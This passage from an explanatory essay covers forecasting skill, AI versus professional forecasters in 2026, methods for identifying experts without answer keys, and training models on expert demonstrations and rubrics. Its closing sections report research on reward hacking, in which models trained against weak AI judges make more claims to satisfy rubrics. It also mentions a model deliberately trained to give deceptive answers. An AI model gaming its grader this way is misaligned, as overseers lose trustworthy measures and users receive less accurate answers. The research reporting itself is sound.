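- **A chance to learn them:** the expert has had long practice, with feedback on whether earlier judgements were right.

Chess meets both conditions. Goldberg's psychologist at the suicide prevention centre lacks the second. More feedback might make that psychologist an expert, but it would not help anyone in a field without regular patterns. Kahneman and Klein counted long-range political forecasting and picking individual stocks among such fields. They also warned that people can feel equally confident whether or not the conditions hold.

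The Good Judgment Project is consistent with what they say about politics, because its questions mostly covered less than a year and its forecasters could take time to research and revise their answers. It showed that the near future of world affairs is predictable enough for some people to forecast it consistently better than others. Nobody could have established this from how confident the analysts were.

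### Training a model on resolved questions

Forecasters say that a question has *resolved* once its answer is known. Resolved questions can train a model as well as test one. A typical method uses reinforcement learning:

1. The developer collects resolved questions, along with news articles published before the answers were known.
2. The model reads a question and the articles, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. It does this several times, and because it chooses its words partly at random, its answers vary.
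3. A program calculates the Brier score of each attempt.
4. Training makes the reasoning in the better attempts more likely and the reasoning in the worse ones less likely.

Suppose a model attempts the same question three times, giving probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, so training favours the reasoning that led to 90%. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.36, 0.49 and 0.81, and training would have favoured the reasoning that led to 60%. A single outcome can therefore reward bad reasoning. Over many questions, though, a model scores best when its probabilities match how often events happen, as a person does. Go programs learn similarly from wins and losses.

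A developer could instead train the model to copy the crowd's forecasts. These are available immediately and are less noisy than outcomes, because a crowd forecast of 70% provides more information about an event's chances than the fact that it happened. But the model would also learn the crowd's shared errors.

History provides far fewer training examples than self-play does. Each event happens only once, and the hundreds of questions that a single election can settle are no more independent than positions from the same game of Go. The developer also has to keep the answers from the model. If the model has already read who won an election, it would score very well by remembering the result, and training would reward memory instead of forecasting. The questions therefore need to be about events after the model's original training data ends, and any search tool has to hide articles published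 after the forecast date.

Many of the AI systems in tournaments use general-purpose models inside a program that manages their research. GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 tournament for AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests for people and AI. According to its developer, the bot runs several news and web searches at once, collects forecasts from different companies' models, and combines the results of repeated attempts.

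Metaculus also enters simple bots of its own and gives them all the same instructions. Before giving a probability, each bot must state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no. Metaculus also tells the bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Such bots combine what models learned from human writing with advice based on human experts' methods, so their results do not show how well a model trained on outcomes alone would forecast.

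### AI against professional forecasters

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots. It chooses the bots by their scores on questions that the professionals do not answer, then compares the teams on a separate set. This prevents bots from being chosen because they were lucky on the questions that decide the result. In spring 2026, 99 questions counted towards the comparison, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' probabilities.

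For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability for it. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
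|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave a probability of 41% to something that happened and the professionals gave it 50%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 49.9%. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they were equally good. In spring, the plausible range for the bots' average score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest advantage.

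In the summer comparison, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, down from nine of the ten in spring.

Choosing the bots by their record mattered. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten. The weaker bots made the combined forecast worse, even though combining forecasts cancels independent errors, as it did for weak chess players. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

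People and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August, shortly before the contest ended. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

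One Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck affects who wins. Rankings also depend on who counts as a competitor. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup. Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that this put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people, but only 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

A third comparison has caused more dispute. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. The AI systems could see these prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a system could score well by repeating them, and points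 out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis, raises a similar problem. It compared 527 forecasters on the benchmark with the market price they had seen, and found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably did better.

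Matching superforecasters on those questions may therefore require little more than copying a well-informed crowd. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence of forecasting ability because the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Together, the results of 2026 suggest that AI now forecasts roughly as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. They don't yet show a lead like AI's lead in chess or Go, but outcomes would reveal one if it appeared.

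### Questions that resolve in decades

Success on short-range questions offers some reason to trust a forecaster on longer ones. In Tetlock's data, as summarised by Atanasov and Himmelstein, experts who gave realistic probabilities on short-range questions tended to do so on long-range questions, with a correlation of 0.53. The ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't also carried over, with a correlation of 0.44. A record on one kind of question can partly substitute for a missing record on another, although the link may weaken as the questions become less alike.

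Another approach is to check whether good forecasters agree. The blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's forecast was 7%, and Preseen's was 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

The agreement is reassuring only if the three did not make the same mistake. They may have relied on much of the same published evidence, and they could all have misjudged how quickly medicine will advance. Even the outcome in 2040 would barely separate the two AI forecasts. If the rate has not halved, the 7% forecast would score 0.005 and the 8.8% forecast would score 0.008. Finding out which system was better would take many such questions, each needing decades to resolve.

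Some questions will never resolve. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of whether electing one party would harm the economy. Only one party takes office, so no one can see how the economy would have done under the other, and a weak economy may be the reason the winner was elected. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on such questions with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, because researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. The game provides outcomes for questions about causes, but someone still has to judge whether skill in the game carries over to real economies.

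*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters without waiting for an outcome. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a version that Ezra Karger and colleagues tested in 2021, in which forecasters predict the combined forecast of a group, such as other people with good records. Their score is the squared distance from that forecast. If a forecaster says 12% and the group's combined forecast is 8%, the score is 0.0016. Forecasters who expect the group to research the question carefully have a reason to do the same, since working out the right answer is often the best way to predict what careful people will say. For a public tournament with questions lasting up to 100 years, Atanasov and Himmelstein expect measures based on other people's forecasts to be the most useful way to identify skill early.

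Reciprocal scoring works badly when a forecaster knows something the others have missed. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. Suppose a forecaster had privately thought the chance was 50%. Under reciprocal scoring against those superforecasters, the honest answer would have received a penalty of 0.20, and an answer of 5% would have received none. The Brier score would have favored the honest answer, with a penalty of 0.25 compared with 0.90 for an answer of 5%.

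## Choosing experts when there is no score

The organisers of a forecasting tournament can choose experts by Brier score, but there is usually no such score for judges of essays, legal advice or research proposals. AI companies face the same problem when they recruit experts to write and grade training data. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* notes that the fields where experts work seldom have an external standard, which is why people need experts there.

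Researchers have proposed several substitutes for a score. They can test a substitute on questions with known answers by checking whether the people chosen with it are also the most accurate.

### Credentials and reputation

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues compared reputation with accuracy in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. After briefly describing their training and careers to one another, they rated themselves and the others from 0 to 10 on how well each would answer a set of factual questions. The organisers knew the answers, some from experiments not yet published.

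Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with the ratings others gave them, and in every workshop, people with more years of experience tended to get higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers calculated the correlation between ratings and accuracy before and after a group discussion in each workshop, and none of the 12 correlations was statistically significant.

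Reputation may still have been useful. In nine of the 12 cases, people with higher ratings tended to be closer to the truth, and the average correlation was about 0.2 in that direction. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant, and the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the most accurate people is to test them. They also found that a group's average answer after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the answer its best-regarded member had given beforehand. Averaging everyone's answers avoids having to choose experts. However, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) point out in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that methods ignoring past performance assume differences between experts are due to chance. Some of those differences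 persist over time, at least in forecasting.

Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), compared standing with accuracy on a larger scale. He followed 284 experts, according to a summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). For each question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position. According to Collins's summary in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. They beat a group of undergraduates but barely did better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance. Neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made a difference to the experts' accuracy.

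Credentials therefore separated experts from students, but not good experts from poor ones. Famous experts may even be worse forecasters. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says that the media prefer confident commentators with a strong story to tell, and that these commentators forecast less accurately on average. When the experts in his study were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

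Specialists can also be too optimistic about their own subject. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, scientists forecast whether laboratory findings would hold up when others repeated the experiments. They were more likely to give high probabilities to studies in their own speciality, and their forecasts there were slightly less accurate, although that difference could have been due to chance. There is also some evidence in favour of credentials. Among 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, those who had published at least one technical report or paper were better at judging how uncertain their answers were. Having the title Doctor or Professor made no clear difference, nor did age or type of employer.

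### Consistency

A good judge should give different answers to different cases and similar answers when the same case comes up again. *Empirical assessment of expertise* combined these two requirements in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination measures how much a judge's answers vary between cases, and inconsistency measures how much they vary when a case is repeated. Suppose three judges each give three essays marks out of ten, then mark the same essays again a month later.

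| Judge | Weak essay | Average essay | Strong essay | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Erratic | 3, 6 | 7, 4 | 5, 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| Mistaken | 9, 8 | 6, 5 | 3, 2 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

The good judge's average marks are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5. Their variance is 9, and multiplying it by 2, the number of rounds of marking, gives a discrimination of 18. The two marks for each essay have a variance of 0.5, so the index is 18 / 0.5 = 36.

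The mistaken judge ranks the essays in exactly the wrong order and gets the same score. Someone who marked essays only by counting words would score even higher, because the inconsistency would be zero and the index infinite. The formulas that Goldberg fitted to psychologists' judgements would also get an infinite score because they were perfectly consistent, even though they still reflected the psychologists' mistaken beliefs.

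Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the CWS index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did difficult sums in their heads, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from several positions. For the golfers, the researchers calculated the index only from how far each ball travelled, without using the distance to the target. Rankings by CWS correlated with rankings by accuracy at 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers.

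Closeness to the group's average answer did better on both tasks, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. Weiss and colleagues consider the average a good substitute for correct answers when people do a task reasonably well.

The index has had mixed results with professionals. Weiss and colleagues describe earlier work in which people directing simulated air traffic scored lower when there were more planes and higher with training. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found no significant difference between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risk in weather scenarios.

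Weiss and colleagues say that a high score on the index is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. They also limit the index to repeatable tasks that produce numbers, and exclude judging the quality of an actor's performance or an artist's work. Repeating a case also creates a problem, because a judge who remembers the first answer can give it again.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

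*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often clinicians make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. It starts with a guess at the right answers, uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rate, and then uses the error rates to improve the guess.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with yes and no equally common among the right answers. Their true error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, whichever answer is right, and their errors are independent. On average, all three agree on 510 questions, Ann disagrees with the other two on 110, Ben on 150 and Cal on 230. Someone who sees only these answers can proceed as follows:

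1. Treat the majority's answer as correct. Ann then appears to be wrong 11% of the time, Ben 15% and Cal 23%.
2. Use these rates to reconsider each question. If Ann disagrees with the others, either she is wrong and they are right (0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072), or she is right and they are both wrong (0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031). Her answer therefore has a 30% chance of being correct.
3. Recalculate the error rates using these chances in place of the majority's answers. They become about 12%, 18% and 28%.
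4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The estimates settle at the true rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. When Ann disagrees with both of the others, her answer has a 49% chance of being correct, so the method narrowly sides with the majority. It would choose her answer if she were slightly more accurate.

The answers alone can't rule out the opposite solution, in which Ann is wrong 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 70%, because it would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement. So someone has to assume that the raters are right more often than wrong.

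The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Suppose instead that Ben and Cal had the same teacher and both fall for the same misleading clue on 20% of the questions. On the rest, each errs independently 10% of the time, so each is wrong on 28% of all questions. Ann still errs independently 10% of the time.

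| | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 29% |
| Ben | 28% | 8% |
| Cal | 28% | 8% |

The method now ranks the best rater as the worst. When Ann disagrees with both other raters, she is right 74% of the time, but the method gives her answer a 2% chance of being right. The incorrect error estimates also predict the exact pattern of agreement that occurred, so nothing in the answers reveals the problem. With more raters, a researcher might notice that some of them agree suspiciously often, but would still have to find out whether they shared a mistake or an insight.

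Researchers now use the method to combine the answers of language models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it over a majority vote when the models make different kinds of errors. Models trained on much the same text may well share many errors. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models and used 400 human labels to set its starting estimates. Outside information like these labels matters more when there are only two raters, because many different pairs of error rates can explain how often they agree.

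### Answers that are more popular than people expect

A majority vote fails when most people share an error, but the people who know better often know they are in the minority. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this to find the right answer. People give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

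Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate this with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most people say east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but the correct answer is west. Suppose that 30% of people know this and expect, on average, that 15% of others will agree with them. The other 70% expect only 10% to say west. The average prediction for west is then:

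0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%

Since 30% of people actually said west, it is surprisingly popular, and the method selects it.

In theory, the method finds the right answer in a large enough crowd even if the crowd does worse than random guessing, according to *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021). MIT News reported that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting in tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

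Rutchick and colleagues tried it on future events and also gave participants a quiz to find out who was knowledgeable.

| Events and forecasters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football games, best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
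| US elections, best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball games, a knowledgeable group | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method's advantage was small even among knowledgeable people, between two and seven events in each study. It did worst relative to the majority among people who merely called themselves experts. To benefit from the method, the researchers first had to identify experts another way, and they used a test with known answers.

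With this method, a fringe belief can also look like a rare insight. Suppose that 10% of people believe a false theory and expect 20% of others to share it, while everyone else expects 3%. The average prediction is 4.7%, which is below the actual 10%, so the false theory is surprisingly popular. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover such cases because it holds only if people form their expectations in a consistent way from a shared starting point.

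Prelec and colleagues write that the method could also apply to judgements of artistic merit and to legal or historical disputes. Their test with art used prices, which researchers can look up, unlike artistic merit.

### Ranking people by who can predict whom

A related idea is to rank people by how well they predict each other. The intuition is that someone with more information can imitate someone with less, but not the other way round. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this idea to language models.

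Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in slides for a talk. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The answer is four, not the obvious three, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. The people who set this question for a 1982 American college admissions test got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is four can guess that most people will say three, but most people who say three won't guess that anyone will say four.

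The simplest version of the rule ranks Alice above Bob if she correctly predicts his answer and he fails to predict hers. But she could also meet this test with an eccentric answer, for example by answering seven when Bob doesn't expect it and correctly guessing that he will say three. Qiu and colleagues say the rule requires people to be honest, to start from the same beliefs and to reason perfectly from what they know.

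The version for language models does not ask them to make predictions. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely Bob's answer is before and after seeing Alice's. Alice's score is:

log p(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − log p(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the estimate from 10% to 30%, she scores 1.10. If it lowers the estimate to 5%, she scores −0.69. Each model's final score is its average over many pairs, which developers can use as a reward in training. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model to give deceptive answers, then trained it on these scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that made the predictions was about 60 times smaller.

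They had answer keys for all their questions, which they used only to check the results. The link between a model's score and its accuracy depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics together | 0.66 |
| All other subjects together | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
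| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method resists deception better in technical subjects because models' starting beliefs differ less there.

Large groups that share a fault are a problem here too. In one test with four copies of a model, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the others, but deceptive copies scored better once they made up at least half the group. Using a smaller model to make the predictions worked better, though results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

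### Inferring skill from what people do

Developers who train a model on demonstrations may have thousands of recorded actions but no ratings. Some methods try to estimate each demonstrator's skill from the actions, which requires an assumption about what poor work looks like. One earlier method treats poor demonstrators as if they chose actions at random, while another assumes that most demonstrations are good.

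*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the differences between demonstrators instead. It trains a model to guess who performed each action. Suppose Ann and Ben supply the same number of actions, and 90% of Ann's are good but only 10% of Ben's are. A good action then has a 90% chance of being Ann's, and a poor one has a 10% chance. The model can therefore sort the actions into two kinds by learning whose actions they resemble. The method starts with random estimates of each person's skill, sorts the actions, updates the estimates and repeats, much as Dawid and Skene's does.

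If 15% of Ann's actions are good and 5% of Ben's are, a good action has a 75% chance of being Ann's and a poor one has a 47% chance. Good and poor actions are now harder to separate. If Ann and Ben were equally skilled, we would learn nothing about an action's quality by guessing who performed it.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots learning to walk, run or swim. Six artificial demonstrators each mixed actions from a well-trained program with actions from an early, poor version of it. The researchers measured precision, the share of actions labelled good that really were good.

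| Share of good actions per demonstrator | Precision after the first stage | Precision after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 99.9% to 100% | 99.9% to 100% |
| 5% to 15% | 43% to 79% | 88% to 99.9% |

When all the demonstrators were weak, between a fifth and more than half of the actions that the first stage labelled good were poor. The second stage corrected most of these errors by updating the labels while the learner practised. But the researchers set this stage to select the true share of good actions, about 10%, and a developer with real demonstrations would not know that share.

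The method can also get good and bad actions reversed, as Dawid and Skene's can. Pan and colleagues therefore had an expert check five actions to establish which kind was good, and found that checking one worked about as well. This is very little supervision, but it requires someone who can recognise a good action.

The test was also favourable because all the poor actions came from the same program. Human demonstrators can differ in style as well as skill. If such a method were applied to the work of several essayists, it might separate plain writers from ornate ones, and an expert who checked five sentences would then be selecting for style rather than skill.

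### What tests with known answers leave uncertain

Researchers tested these substitutes on sums, putts, state capitals, exam questions and simulated robots because they could check whether a method had picked the right people. Anyone who uses the same method to choose judges of essays or philosophical arguments has to assume that it works similarly there. Qiu and colleagues' results make this assumption risky. The correlation between score and accuracy ranged from 0.82 to −0.56 across subjects with answer keys, and nobody could measure it in a subject without one.

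Consistency and agreement may also identify experts unusually well in subjects with known answers, because people who do arithmetic or play golf get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought expert intuition requires. Without that feedback, a shared error can last for generations, and the people who learned it most thoroughly may seem the most consistent and agree most with their colleagues.

There may not even be a right answer. *DAiSEE* (2016) introduced a collection of video clips, used Dawid and Skene's method to decide how bored, confused or frustrated the people in them were, and treated the results as the truth. If critics were shown many pairs of novels and voted on which novel in each pair was better, the method would likewise assign every critic an error rate, but that rate might only measure how far the critic's taste was from that of the others.

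These methods are more reliable for ruling people out than for choosing them. A judge who gives the same essay a 3 one month and an 8 the next can't have been right both times. A developer can remove such judges without an answer key, but still has to decide between consistent judges who disagree.

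## Professional work: training on expert demonstrations, rubrics and comparisons

Lawyers, bankers, consultants and doctors produce contracts, valuations, reports and advice. The consequences of this work are hard to use as a measure of success because they come late and depend on many other things. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until a dispute arises years later, and a sound investment proposal can still lose money. AI companies therefore pay professionals to show models how to do the work, or to judge what the models produce.

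### Who supplies the data

For GDPval, its test of AI on office work, OpenAI hired people from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the economy. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. One task is to write a formal report to a chief of police about buying new rifles.

Specialist companies also recruit professionals on behalf of AI developers. One of them, Mercor, publishes its own tests in *APEX Benchmarks*. Its experts helped write tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours and require ordinary office software. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 data suppliers to obtain 206 tasks for a test called GDPx (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria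 for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Requiring a minimum number of years in a job keeps out novices, but years of experience, like other credentials, are a weak guide to who is best. Recruiters could ask for work samples instead, but then someone has to judge the samples.

Developers can use what the professionals produce for both training and testing:

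| What the professional supplies | Use in training | Use in testing |
|---|---|---|
| A finished piece of work | The model learns to produce something similar | Graders compare the model's work with it |
| A choice between two answers | A reward model learns to predict such choices | The developer counts how often the model wins |
| A rubric for a particular task | A judge uses it to score the model's attempts | A judge uses it to score the finished model |

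### Demonstrations, then comparisons

Training usually starts with *fine-tuning*, which means training a general model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning on requests paired with experts' answers is behaviour cloning.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, set the pattern for later work. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to users' requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored higher. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

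A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The probability it assigns to a rater preferring answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the loss, which is −log of the probability predicted for the rater's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

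Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale, where a difference of 1 in r equals about 174 points. For the reward model, each comparison is in effect a game between two answers, except that a rater decides the winner instead of the rules.

A comparison also leaves out the expert's reasons, which a rubric makes explicit. If a lawyer prefers the longer of two memos because it covers an extra risk, the reward model may learn that longer memos are better. Gunjal and colleagues say that such models tend to pick up superficial features like length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons.

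### One rubric, from prompt to score

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics to score a model's answers in reinforcement learning. One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and whose blood is dangerously acidic. In the reference answer, a full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended starting dose is about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

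A language model turned this reference answer into a rubric of seven criteria, each with a category that determined its weight. Suppose the model being trained writes two answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. Answer B is two sentences long and recommends about 150 mEq, noting that a faster correction would be risky.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
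|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 (essential) | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 (important) | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 (important) | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 (optional) | No | No |
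| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 (pitfall) | No | Yes |

The score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all seven, which is 5.3. A gets 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32, and B gets 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49.

In the experiments, the judge was another language model. The model in training wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely. If the average in this example were 0.40, training would make B more likely and A less likely.

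This depends on the judge checking both parts of the fourth criterion, because A meets only the first. A judge that overlooked the second part would give A 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45, and training would then encourage an answer that could harm the patient.

The rubric also depends on the reference answer. A doctor with good reasons for starting at 100 mEq would fail an essential criterion. A rubric like this is an expert label split into parts, so it repeats any mistake in the reference answer.

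Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training the same small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, then tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives a mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| AI judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
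| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

In all the rubric versions here, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the weights.

Training on rubrics did much better than copying experts on HealthBench, but HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, which favours models that have learned to satisfy them. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence because it used a multiple-choice science test, where each answer is either right or wrong. On that test, the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on an AI judge's marks out of ten. The corresponding gain on HealthBench was up to 31%.

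### Why judging can reach further than demonstrating

Experts can often recognise better work than they could produce. A senior lawyer may notice that a colleague's contract lacks a clause they would have forgotten in their own. Someone writing a rubric can also take time to list everything a perfect answer would contain, although few doctors would include it all with a patient waiting.

To estimate how much this could help, suppose that a model's drafts are on average as good as a particular lawyer's, and that their quality follows a bell curve. The best of 16 drafts will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average. If the lawyer's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the draft the lawyer rates highest will still be about 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 81% of drafts. Training the model to write more drafts like that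 one would take it past the lawyer's level, and the process could then be repeated.

The improvement can continue only while the lawyer's ratings correlate with quality. Training penalises the faults the lawyer can see, so those disappear first, and the drafts come to differ mainly in ways the lawyer can't judge. The correlation then falls towards zero, and choosing the highest-rated draft no longer gives a better one, whether there are 16 to choose from or 16,000.

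How much easier it is for experts to recognise good work than to produce it depends on the task. Checking a sum in a valuation takes seconds. Checking whether a court decision supports the claim in a legal memo may mean reading the whole decision, which is much of the work of writing the memo. Judging whether a business strategy was wise may be as hard as devising it.

### When a model learns to satisfy the judge

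Few experts read the thousands of answers a model produces in training. An AI judge reads them instead, so the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, measured it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments by the weak judge early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

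Performance on HealthBench followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, it improved for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The judge's most common error, a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion, as with the calculation in the bicarbonate example.

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini. Gunjal and colleagues had used it as the judge both in training and in their main tests, so some of the improvement they measured may have been of this kind.

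A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Leading models preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubric, but preferred those of the model from before this training when they graded without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded an answer for mentioning something, so a model can meet more of them by making more claims, and it loses little for false claims that the rubric doesn't list as errors.

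All the judges in this comparison were AI models. They agreed with human graders about as closely as human graders agreed with one another, so they are a reasonable check but not an independent measure of quality.

#### Planted flaws

It is hard to show that a judge's flaw caused a model's behaviour when the judge's flaws are unknown. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately introduced known flaws. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise, and separately recorded the score without this addition.

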